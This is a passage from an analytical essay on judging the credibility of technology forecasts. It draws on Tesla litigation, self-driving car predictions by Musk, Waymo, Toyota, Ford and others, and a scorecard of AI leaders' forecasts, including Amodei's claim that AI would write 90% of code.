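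The investors appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on December 2, 2025, in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), which doesn't set a precedent. The judges considered eight statements about timing and held that at least four were clearly opinions. To show that an opinion was misleading, the investors had to show that the speaker didn't believe it, that it contained a false fact, or that it hid the weakness of its basis. They hadn't shown that Musk didn't believe his own dates. Tesla had told California regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

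The investors also had to show fraudulent intent or extreme recklessness. As evidence, they cited Musk's sale of a large part of his available shares. The judges replied that he sold them after the bad news came out and that he needed cash to buy Twitter. They also counted Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned as evidence against intent to deceive. A company can easily repeat such warnings, so they aren't a sign that its managers privately expect a delay.

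The appeal judges then refused to rehear the case, according to a January 9 report by Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). Another investor had filed a similar suit in Texas in August 2025. In April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that the company had already defeated "nearly identical allegations", according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*. In October 2026 an appeals court also overturned an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

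The investors' case depended on whether Musk was sincere when he gave his dates. A sincere forecaster can still be years too early every time, so none of these rulings means that his dates were reasonable guides to the future.

#### Claims about the present

Companies take a greater legal risk when they describe what their technology can already do than when they predict what it will do. In March 2025 a judge in Michigan dismissed most of an investor lawsuit against General Motors over its Cruise robotaxis. She let the investors proceed with claims about statements by people at Cruise that conveyed the technology was already good enough to run a revenue-generating robotaxi business. Those claims had also failed by February 2026, according to Paul, Weiss (2026), the law firm that represented General Motors.

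Other recent rulings are similar. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit against the solar company SunPower because investors hadn't shown that managers knew, when they warned about a risk, that it had already materialized, according to Alston & Bird's *Risk Factors Are Forward-Looking by Design* (2026). But regulators are paying more attention to statements about AI. The law firm Cooley (2026) reported that the SEC's examiners made claims about AI capabilities one of their priorities for 2026.

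#### What private companies escape

A privately held AI company faces fewer checks on its forecasts. It doesn't have to publish audited results every year, so outsiders have fewer numbers to compare with its forecasts. It has no daily share price to fall when it misses a date, and investors who sue as a group usually cite such a fall. It can also tell one investor more than another, which American rules restrict for listed companies.

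The law against fraud also covers private companies' share sales. Elizabeth Holmes went to prison for deceiving investors in Theranos, a private blood-testing company, mostly about what its machines could already do. A private company's forecasts have less legal protection, because the 1995 safe harbor covers only companies that file regular reports with the SEC. Lawsuits may still be less likely, because its investors are fewer and richer, often see confidential documents, and may prefer to stay on good terms with the founder.

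A private company's forecast can also move the shares of listed companies. If the head of a private AI laboratory predicts AGI in two years, shares in chipmakers may rise. People who buy those shares and lose money would struggle to sue the laboratory, because it didn't sell them anything and wasn't talking about the chipmakers.

If an AI company lists its shares, it will start publishing results that outsiders can check, and the safe harbor can protect its later forecasts. Congress excluded forecasts made as part of an initial public offering from that protection, so the prospectus may be a better guide to the company's beliefs than the interviews its founder gave the year before.

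### From next year's profit to a technology ten years away

Managers with a motive to shade their forecasts do so more when it is harder to catch them, and this is the most useful finding for AGI. Exaggeration about AGI is much harder to catch than exaggeration about profits, because nobody audits AGI, its definition is in dispute, and forecasters can always blame delays on the difficulty of research. Corporate forecasts also tend to be more optimistic the further ahead they look. This too suggests more bias in AGI timelines, although a trend measured over months shouldn't be extended to a decade.

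Phillip Stocken worked out that a manager who talks to the same investors repeatedly will almost always tell the truth, provided that the manager cares enough about the future, investors judge the forecasts over a long enough period, and later accounts are a good enough check on what the manager said. A manager who forecasts profits every quarter for ten years gives investors 40 results to judge, while someone who forecasts AGI in ten years gives them only one, and by then the forecaster may have retired or become very rich.

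A company's shorter forecasts can partly fill this gap. If it predicts what its models will do next year, readers can check the results, and a good record is some reason to listen to its longer forecasts. But a company could be excellent at predicting its next model and still have little idea how many more it needs to reach AGI.

The size of these errors can't be applied to AGI timelines, since an error of 45 cents on a $30 share doesn't convert into years. Software delays and railway cost overruns are closer comparisons, but railway builders misjudge the cost of a kind of project that they know is possible and have seen done hundreds of times. An AGI forecaster may be wrong about which problems remain.

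The direction of the error doesn't always carry over either. Research can go faster than anyone planned, while railway projects rarely do. Some of the studies also found forecasts that were unbiased or too low, usually where the forecaster feared a lawsuit, a new competitor or disappointing investors. Before moving an AI company's date later, a listener needs some idea of what the company would lose by being wrong, and whether it would rather predict a date that is too early or too late.

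## Features that separate informative forecasts from promotion

Listeners rarely know what a company would lose by being wrong, because most contracts, pay deals and internal plans are secret. But they can look at how the speaker words the forecast, what the speaker predicted before, and what the company does next. Eight questions may help:

- Is the event checkable, so that a supporter and a critic would agree on whether it had happened?
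- Is the deadline close?
- Does the speaker give a probability or a range?
- Have the speaker's earlier forecasts of the same kind come true?
- Does the speaker name the obstacles that remain?
- Does the speaker say the same thing in private as in public?
- Will the speaker lose something if the forecast is wrong?
- Does the forecast go against the speaker's interest?

Some of the worst car forecasts would have passed several of these tests, so the questions can't all deserve the same weight.

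### Wording, record and obstacles

Ford's 2016 promise of a car with no steering wheel was easy to check, and it failed. Naming a checkable event doesn't make a forecast more likely to come true, but nobody can learn from the result without one. In January 2017, Ackerman interviewed Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's AI laboratory, for *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*. Pratt pointed out that "full autonomy" could describe a car alone in a dedicated lane, much like a train on rails, or a car that can handle Rome's worst traffic in the rain. He advised asking any company that used the phrase which hours, weather and traffic it meant.

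A close deadline is weaker evidence of an informative forecast than it seems. Musk's yearly promises of full autonomy had some of the shortest deadlines in the industry and were among the least accurate. His forecasts for the next few months were more accurate when they concerned a particular city or factory. A close deadline seems to help when the speaker can already see what work remains. Otherwise, it only lets listeners find out sooner whether the forecast was right.

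A probability is useful if the speaker stands to lose something by being wrong. Christiano backed his 60% with bets. In December 2026, Musk said he was 99% confident of unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth the following year, and Ehsan noted that this was a personal forecast, separate from Tesla's guidance. Someone who believes 99% should be willing to risk $90 to win $1. Without a bet, or a long series of such forecasts to check, "99%" means little more than "for sure", the phrase Musk used in 2019 when he predicted a million robotaxis.

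A bad record matters most when the speaker keeps making the same forecast in the same way. Musk's early missed dates for full autonomy were good evidence that he would miss the later ones. Christiano, by contrast, lost about a dozen bets, worked out why, and then made an excellent forecast.

Naming obstacles helped listeners more than other kinds of wording did. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, told an audience in Austin in March 2016 that the wait might be three years or thirty, and was "a bit of both", according to The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). He explained this range by naming snow and the difficulty of predicting other road users as obstacles, and expected the cars to arrive first where the weather was good and the roads were easy, according to Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW*. Google's first selected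 riders took driverless trips three years and eight months later, in the desert suburbs of Phoenix.

Pratt was even more specific, telling Ackerman that the world's cars drive roughly 10 trillion miles a year, so a few million test miles would miss most of the rare situations that make driving hard. By September 2026, Waymo had driven about 270 million driverless miles, less than 0.003% of one year's driving by his estimate, and its cars still mishandled some construction zones.

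A speaker can also name the wrong obstacles. Pratt doubted that a remote worker could suddenly take over from a car in trouble. Waymo mostly avoided this problem by having the car stop and send a request for advice. Hubbard reports that this happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. Some obstacles also serve as excuses. Musk usually cites regulators, whose delays would let him miss a date without having been wrong about the car.

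Agreement between a company's public and private statements is excellent evidence that its forecast is informative, but outsiders can rarely check for it. Tesla told California's regulators that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, which is a much weaker claim than the ones he made to investors. For most other companies, outsiders don't know what managers said to each other.

### Four insiders who urged caution

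People often find caution from an insider especially credible because it seems to go against the speaker's interests. Four such statements from the car industry come up repeatedly, and in each case it matters what else the speaker said at the time.

#### Gill Pratt, January 2017

In *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), the Toyota Research Institute's transcript of Toyota's press conference at the electronics show, Pratt said that nobody in the car or computer industries was "close to achieving true level 5 autonomy", meaning a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions. He said it would take many years of machine learning and far more testing than anyone had done. He also made a forecast with a deadline. He thought it likely that within a decade several manufacturers would have Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within limits, running in specific places. He expected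 it to take decades for such cars to become a significant part of American traffic.

His forecast for the decade ending in January 2027 was right. Waymo gives driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and Tesla in eight, and Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco, but no car has reached Level 5.

Pratt was also right that Level 3, where the car drives but must hand over to a person when it gets into difficulty, might be as hard as Level 4. He reasoned that a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 100 feet a second, so it would have to spot a problem about 1,500 feet ahead to give a distracted driver 15 seconds' warning. The public could hail a driverless taxi in Phoenix before carmakers had put more than a handful of Level 3 cars on the road.

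Pratt's caution did Toyota little harm, though. He told Ackerman that most companies came to the show to sell, while Toyota had no trouble selling cars and could use the occasion to educate people. Toyota was developing a system called Guardian that would leave a person driving and intervene only to prevent a crash, so a long wait for driverless cars suited it. The Truth About Cars' *Beige Screen of Death* (2017) attributed Toyota's reluctance as much to fear of lawsuits as to the state of the technology. Since Toyota sacrificed so little, the main reason to believe Pratt was that he gave reasons other people could check.

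#### John Krafcik, November 2018

Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told a Wall Street Journal conference on November 13, 2018 that driverless cars would not be everywhere for decades. He expected them to need driver assistance for many years and couldn't envision them ever working in all weather without some "user interaction", according to Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018). "Autonomy always will have some constraints", he said, according to a CNET report reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Autonomous cars won't ever be able to drive in all conditions* (2018).

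Krafcik's claim that there will "always" be constraints has held up for eight years, as Waymo's freeway ban and storm closures show, but a claim about "always" can only be disproved, never confirmed. If his remark about assistance meant a person in the car to help, he was too pessimistic about his own company, which opened a service to the public without one less than two years later. At the same event, he was too optimistic about trucks. He intended Waymo to have a "material impact" on trucking within a couple of years, but it stopped working on trucks in 2023.

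The timing may explain some of the caution. Waymo was weeks from launching a paid service that would grow slowly and keep safety drivers in most of its cars, so it had reason to lower expectations first, as managers do when they talk down analysts' forecasts before announcing profits. In March of the same year, when it needed to sound ambitious, Waymo had announced a partnership to build 20,000 driverless Jaguars by 2022, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo CEO*.

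#### Chris Urmson, April 2019

After leaving Google, Urmson ran Aurora, a start-up that sold self-driving software. While there, he told a podcast host that he expected small deployments of driverless cars within five years, then a gradual spread over another "30 to 50 years", according to The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*. In a June interview with Slate, quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he said the first stage would involve "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles".

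The five-year forecast from 2019 was accurate. In May 2024 Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week with several hundred cars. The 30-to-50-year forecast is for 2049 to 2069, so nobody can score it yet.

Most people who quote Urmson remember only his figure of 30 to 50 years. In May 2019, Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* treated it as a reality check from "a doer and a striver", and took it to mean that cars able to drive anywhere were that far away. Urmson's words describe how long the cars would take to spread, not how long until they first appeared. A forecast in 1910 that cars were decades away would have been wrong, even though cars took decades to replace horses.

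A reader then replied to Brooks with other interviews Urmson had given. In March 2018 Urmson had talked of tens of thousands of vehicles by 2020 or 2021, and in early 2019 of tens of thousands within five years. Those numbers were far too high. Within about fifteen months, a well-informed person had given estimates that differed by a factor of ten or more, and people now repeat the one that sounds wise today. The slow forecast didn't obviously hurt him either, since his company, Aurora, had started years after Waymo and could benefit from having more time to catch up.

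#### Ford, April 2019

Jim Hackett, Ford's chief executive, told the Detroit Economic Club on April 9, 2019, that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Hackett said Ford's first self-driving car was still coming in 2021, but its uses would be "narrow, what we call geo-fenced, because the problem is so complex", according to Naughton, who reported the speech for Bloomberg.

Hackett was right to admit Ford's earlier error, but his revised forecast was also wrong, since Ford never opened a driverless service of any size. Someone who concluded from the admission that Ford had corrected its error would have taken the revised forecast at face value, the same mistake investors make with bad news from managers.

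Hackett also had little to lose by making the admission. The date came from Mark Fields, whom he had replaced in May 2017, and Hackett was reviewing the plans by that August, according to *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* (Meyer, 2017). New chief executives often find fault with their predecessors' promises, and by 2019 most people in the industry had lowered their expectations.

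Pratt, Urmson, Krafcik and Hackett each combined caution about the long run with a nearer forecast, and only the nearer forecasts have been properly tested. Pratt's and Urmson's came true, but Krafcik's forecast about trucks and Hackett's about 2021 didn't. Sounding cautious about the long run therefore didn't guarantee accurate forecasts about the next few years.

### Acts that cost something

A company can easily announce a date whether or not its cars work. A useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a statement or act is if the forecast is true than if it is false.

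Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25% chance that a company's cars are ready for a driverless service. If 90% of companies with ready cars would announce a launch date, and so would 60% of those without, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and an announcement raises the listener's estimate only to 33%. If 80% of companies with ready cars would let them carry the public with nobody at the wheel, but only 10% of the others would, the ratio is 8, and seeing a company do this raises the estimate from 25% to 73%. These percentages are invented, but carrying passengers in cars that aren't ready is more dangerous than announcing a date, so doing it is stronger evidence that the cars are ready.

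#### Removing the safety driver

A company that takes the human out of the car can no longer blame that person for a crash, and one bad crash can end its robotaxi business, as happened to Cruise. Waymo took this step years before Tesla, although Tesla had promised more and sooner. Anyone who ignored both companies' statements and counted the cars each ran with no one in the driver's seat would therefore have ranked them correctly throughout.

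Even removing the safety drivers is evidence only about the streets where the cars run. Cruise also removed its drivers, and its service later closed. Removing them showed that the company trusted its cars in part of San Francisco, but didn't show whether it could make money or expand.

#### Accepting liability

A driver who must supervise the car usually takes the blame for a crash. A carmaker that accepts liability instead is risking its own money on its software. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode, but it had no such cars on sale, so the promise exposed it to no claims at the time. Mercedes-Benz did take responsibility for a Level 3 system that it began selling in Germany in 2022. It restricted the system to slow traffic on certain motorways, and those limits were a better guide to what the car could do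 than most speeches.

For Tesla owners, the equivalent sign would be Tesla offering to pay for crashes that happen while customers' own cars drive unsupervised. Ehsan noted that insurers and courts still have to decide who pays when a driverless car crashes.

#### Publishing safety data

In September 2026, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes that would have caused injuries. It published the data and method behind the estimate, and its criteria for deciding whether its software is ready for the road. Publishing these is risky for the company because critics can redo the calculations and hold it to its own criteria, so a company with bad results would probably keep them private.

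Seven weeks later, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an imminent hazard. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) compares the two findings. Both can be true, because a car that crashes less than people do on average can still do something dangerous at the entrance to a construction zone, and such places make up very few of its miles.

Data that a regulator requires are weaker evidence of a company's confidence, but the company has less chance to report only the flattering parts. Waymo's filings in California show 201 collisions in the third quarter, counting any contact, however minor. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters Hubbard compared. The filings also show that rides fell 3% from the previous quarter, which Waymo had no reason to advertise.

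#### Spending one's own money

Ford committed more than $4 billion to self-driving cars through 2023, including over $1 billion for Argo AI, according to Slashdot's *Ford CEO Says the Company 'Overestimated' Self-Driving Cars* (2019). Argo closed in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up on it.

A company's heavy spending is good evidence that it believes its forecast but poor evidence that the forecast is accurate, because a small chance of a huge business can justify the spending, just as it can justify a high valuation. The company might also be spending because it fears a rival will succeed. And the chief executive who makes the decision is mostly risking shareholders' money.

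### A running service and an unsolved problem

Waymo's target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 is a forecast about expanding a service that already works, whereas Musk's promises of full autonomy depended on engineers solving a problem nobody had solved. Both forecasts missed, but by very different amounts.

Waymo's target of one million weekly trips in 2026 looked safe when the company gave it. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, repeated the target in February 2026, when the service was giving about 400,000 rides a week, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Weekly rides grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, Oh reported for Sherwood News. They had doubled about every seven months, and at that pace Waymo would have passed a million in October or November.

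If Waymo's year-end figure is 650,000 rides, as FutureSearch expects, the company will have reached 65% of its target. But it will have achieved only about 42% of the growth it promised from Mawakana's starting figure of 400,000. The second percentage is a fairer score because those 400,000 rides were already happening. Even so, Waymo will have come closer to its target than Tesla, which had no robotaxis when Musk's deadline for a million of them passed in 2020.

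An operating company knows its waiting times, repair bills and supply of new cars, and a manager who plans from these is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. Waymo's target looked like this kind of ordinary business forecast, but it also depended on an unsolved problem, which was getting the cars to cope with situations they hadn't yet met in large numbers. Rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June. Hubbard connected the dip with a pause in freeway driving that followed incidents in construction zones.

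### Five forecasts and the problem of hindsight

The table compares five forecasts whose results are known or nearly certain. It leaves out private statements because nobody outside the companies knows enough about them.

| | Ford, 2016 | Musk, April 2019 | Pratt, 2017 | Urmson, June 2019 | Waymo, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | High-volume driverless car in 2021 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Several makers at Level 4 in some places by 2027 | Up to a few thousand vehicles by 2024 | A million rides a week by end of 2026 |
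| Checkable event | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline within two years | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Probability or range | No | No | Partly ("likely") | Yes | No |
| Good earlier record | None to judge | No | None to judge | Mixed | Mixed |
| Technical obstacles named | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Costly if wrong | Yes | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Against interest | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
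| Outcome | Missed | Missed | Came true | Came true | Almost certain to miss |

The forecasts that came true were more likely to give a range, name obstacles and conflict somewhat with the speaker's interest. They were no more likely to describe a checkable event or set a close deadline. These patterns are weak evidence because there are only five forecasts. A feature unrelated to accuracy that appears at random in two of the five has a one in ten chance of appearing in exactly the two that came true. With seven such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 52%.

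The two successful forecasts were also easier to get right. Pratt and Urmson said only that some cars would run in some places, while the other three predicted large-scale deployment. Anyone choosing cases in 2026 also knows how the forecasts turned out, and is likely to pick cautious people who were right and overlook those who said in 2017 that no car would ever drive itself through San Francisco.

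The speakers weren't very independent of one another. Urmson led Google's project, and Krafcik ran the company it became. Pratt's chief technology officer at Toyota, James Kuffner, had helped develop the Google car, as Ackerman mentioned. Much of the industry's best-known caution may therefore come from one group of engineers who had learned a lesson together.

### How a promoter could pass each test

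The counts are so small that any ranking of these features has to depend partly on how hard each one is to fake. The strongest evidence comes first.

| Feature | Why it ranks here | How a speaker could imitate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cost if wrong | Empty driver's seats ranked Waymo and Tesla correctly for years | Run a few cars on easy streets, with staff watching remotely |
| Past accuracy | Musk's misses on full autonomy predicted more misses | Make many easy forecasts and advertise the success rate |
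| Public and private agreement | Hard to fake, but outsiders seldom see it | Leak a confident memo |
| Named obstacles | Pratt's and Urmson's matched what later went wrong | List problems that are nearly solved, or blame regulators |
| Against interest | Mixed results, and the speaker's interest was rarely clear | Admit an old mistake while announcing a new date |
| A checkable event | Needed for scoring, but common among the misses | Name an exact event far enough away that nobody will remember |
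| A close deadline | Helps with running services, much less with unsolved problems | Say "next year" every year |
| A probability or range | Almost no executive gave one with anything at stake | Say "99%" |

Two forecasts for the end of 2027 will test this order without hindsight. Musk predicts unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth. Waymo plans to expand its fleet from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000, according to an October report, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

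Waymo will fund the plan partly with $5 billion it has borrowed, which is a reason to believe it is serious, since it must repay the debt even if the cars don't attract passengers. But there is also reason to expect it to be late. Its fleet grew by about 1,500 vehicles in the eleven months to November 2026, and it would have to add vehicles nearly nine times as fast to reach 20,000 on time. Readers who accept the ranking should still expect Waymo to come much closer to its target than Tesla does to operating everywhere on Earth.

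## How AI companies' own forecasts have fared

Some of the AI companies' own forecasts can already be checked, while Musk's and Waymo's forecasts for 2027 can't be for another year. The AI forecasts are harder to score than the car forecasts. It is usually obvious whether a car has a driver, but "research intern" and "90 percent of the code" can each describe several situations, some of which occurred about a year before others.

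The table follows the coding rules used for the cars. Its speakers are:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude
- Sam Altman and his company, OpenAI
- Elon Musk, who also founded the AI company xAI
- Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs

| Speaker and date | Event, in the speaker's terms | Due | Position in early December 2026 | Revision |
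| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model that "could" pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Came true | None |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | Depends on whose code | Restated, not withdrawn |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do any remote work (70% to 80% confident) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not due | February 2026: one to two years |
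| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly true, in software | None |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights ("likely") | End of 2026 | Came true | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An AI research assistant at the level of an intern (goal) | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure | None |
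| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher (goal) | March 2028 | Not due | Kept in September 2026 |
| Altman, 2026 | OpenAI declares AGI internally | December 2026 | Not due | None |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | July 2025 | Missed | See next row |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Missed | January 2026: end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
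| Hassabis, March 2025 | AI with all of people's cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 | Not due | January 2026: even chance by 2030 |
| Legg, December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI, most likely in 2025, with an average date of 2028 | No single deadline | Open | December 2025: even chance by 2028 of a "minimal" AGI |

Seven of the twelve AI forecasts have come due. Three came true, Musk's two were wrong, and whether the other two came true depends on how we read them. None of the car companies' fifteen forecasts clearly came true. But the AI forecasts were easier to get right, because Amodei and Altman hedged several of theirs, OpenAI decided for itself whether it had built an AI intern, and most of the seven were for dates less than two years away.

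Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a much longer list, gives a worse impression, with 44 missed predictions by 30 people since 1950. It collects only misses, so it can't show how often anyone was right. Two of the 44 were too pessimistic, but the list includes only deadlines that have passed, so it leaves out most forecasts of a long wait for something AI can already do. It also counts Legg's forecast as a miss because of an early date that he called only plausible.

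### Whose code, and how much of the work

In a public interview on March 10, 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs, and he added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

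The narrowest reading is that he meant only code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, assessed that reading in October 2025, about a month after the later deadline. It drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. AI wrote about 90% of merged code (code added to the shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but the company average was roughly 50%. If all useful code is counted, including single-use scripts, AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

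Amodei gave a more favorable account. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists reported his first answer. Redwood Research concluded that Amodei's offhand remarks deserve little trust, even on simple factual questions, but that specific claims in Anthropic's formal documents are trustworthy because more people check them.

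The formal documents came later and were more careful. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. According to a footnote, the company's leaders were including scripts and experimental code when they said 90% or more, and the 80% figure was conservative because other automatic tools, not people, had written some of the remaining lines. In November, Anthropic reported in an amended prospectus for its planned share listing that Claude had written more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

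If the two documents count roughly the same thing, the share of Anthropic's merged code written by AI passed 90% about 15 to 18 months after Amodei made his forecast. He had predicted six months at most, so it took 2.5 to 3 times as long as his upper limit. Redwood Research, which was skeptical of his forecast, had guessed 9 to 15 months, which was probably a little early too.

The forecast did much worse as a claim about the whole industry. When the deadline passed, The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI was producing about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. In January, Fortune (2026) judged the prediction largely true of Anthropic, but put AI's share of code at 20% to 40% for most other businesses.

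The industry's share then rose quickly. DX, a company that measures programmers' productivity, put it at 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026, based on reports from developers at more than 400 companies (*AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, 2026). Its figure was 27.4% for the previous quarter and 22% for the one before, according to daily.dev (2026). Such a jump in self-reported data is a bit suspicious, and DX warned that developers may overstate their use of AI if they think their employer rewards it.

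But JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a separate survey of more than 15,000 developers between May and July, found something similar. Respondents said agents wrote about 47% of their code without help. JetBrains averaged the midpoints of broad answer ranges, which made the shares for agents, joint work and unaided people add up to 112%, so the true figure may be closer to 42%. About 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, so sixteen months after the forecast, something like it was true for perhaps a fifth of the profession.

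#### Lines of code and useful work

Many people took the 90% claim to be about how much of the work AI would do. Lines of code are a poor measure of that, since AI can produce them with very little effort. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic said almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times the 2024 volume, Europa Press reported. The two figures may not be quite comparable, because a few people running huge numbers of agents could raise the mean. Still, it is implausible that the engineers became more than five times as productive between spring and summer.

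METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate from Anthropic's code volumes how much AI raises its researchers' productivity. One set of assumptions, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code the most, gave a multiple of 2.33 to 2.66. METR said even this could be too high, because the AI's code might be more than twice as long as a person's for the same result, and some of it might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. In its safety report on its Mythos model, Anthropic put the overall gain in research and development "well short of" a doubling.

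AI writes more than 90% of the code at Anthropic, but Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by another of the company's measures, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development by September 2026.

| Version of the 90% claim | Around the deadline | Latest figure | When it came true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged code, some Anthropic teams | About 90% | None published | By October 2025 |
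| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | 90% or more | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Merged code, all of Anthropic | About 50% | Over 90% | Summer 2026 |
| Code across the industry | 20% to 25% | 42% to 52% | Not by mid-2026 |
| Research and development work at Anthropic | Unknown | 26% | Not yet |

Amodei's forecast was therefore about a month late, about a year late or still wrong, depending on the row. He relied on a favorable row when he called it "absolutely true". Listeners had the most reason to care about the last two rows, because the question was about jobs.

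### OpenAI's agents and its research intern

In a blog post in January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself instead of answering one question at a time. Some programmers had changed how they worked by the end of the year. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said in late January 2026 that he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

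Most people's work hadn't changed much, even at OpenAI. At the start of 2026, the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a person. Agents had only begun to do more work than people in June. Altman correctly predicted the change but expected it to matter inside OpenAI about six months before it did.

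On a livestream in October 2025, Altman said OpenAI was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

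OpenAI named a month and delivered on time, which is the best result for any company in either the car table or the AI table. But OpenAI judged its own success. Its data show that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim. Still, a stricter judge could have waited another year to declare success, and both judgments would have been defensible.

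OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its goal for March 2028, but that goal has the same ambiguity. The company describes an automated researcher as one that works "under human supervision" to advance AI. In August 2026 people still set the company's research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote. Anyone scoring the 2028 goal would do well to decide now whether an agent that never chooses its own research question would count.

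### Dates for AGI

None of the less hedged forecasts about AGI itself has come true yet, but we can check whether their dates keep moving. Legg's have had a drift rate of about zero over sixteen years. In December 2009 he wrote that human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with an average date of 2028, and he left this unchanged two years later. In 2023 and again in December 2025, he gave an even chance by 2028. However, his later target of "minimal" AGI, which can do the cognitive things that people typically can, may be easier than his original one.

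Hassabis's forecast has also been steady. He has said that when DeepMind's founders began in 2010, they expected AGI to take about 20 years, and in January 2026 he still gave roughly even odds of AGI by 2030. His standard is stricter than most, since he counts a system as AGI only if it has every cognitive ability that people have, including scientific creativity.

Musk's AI forecasts have slipped like his self-driving forecasts, but more slowly. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people by mid-2025. In April 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. His main date therefore moved one year later over 1.8 years, a drift rate of about 0.6 years per year, compared with close to 1 for full self-driving.

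There is decent evidence that AI was not smarter than every person at the end of 2025. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path while working with Claude, and asked its models to suggest the next step. In 51% of them, the best model of November 2025 suggested a better step than the researcher had taken, even though the moments were picked because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, so the percentages are rough.

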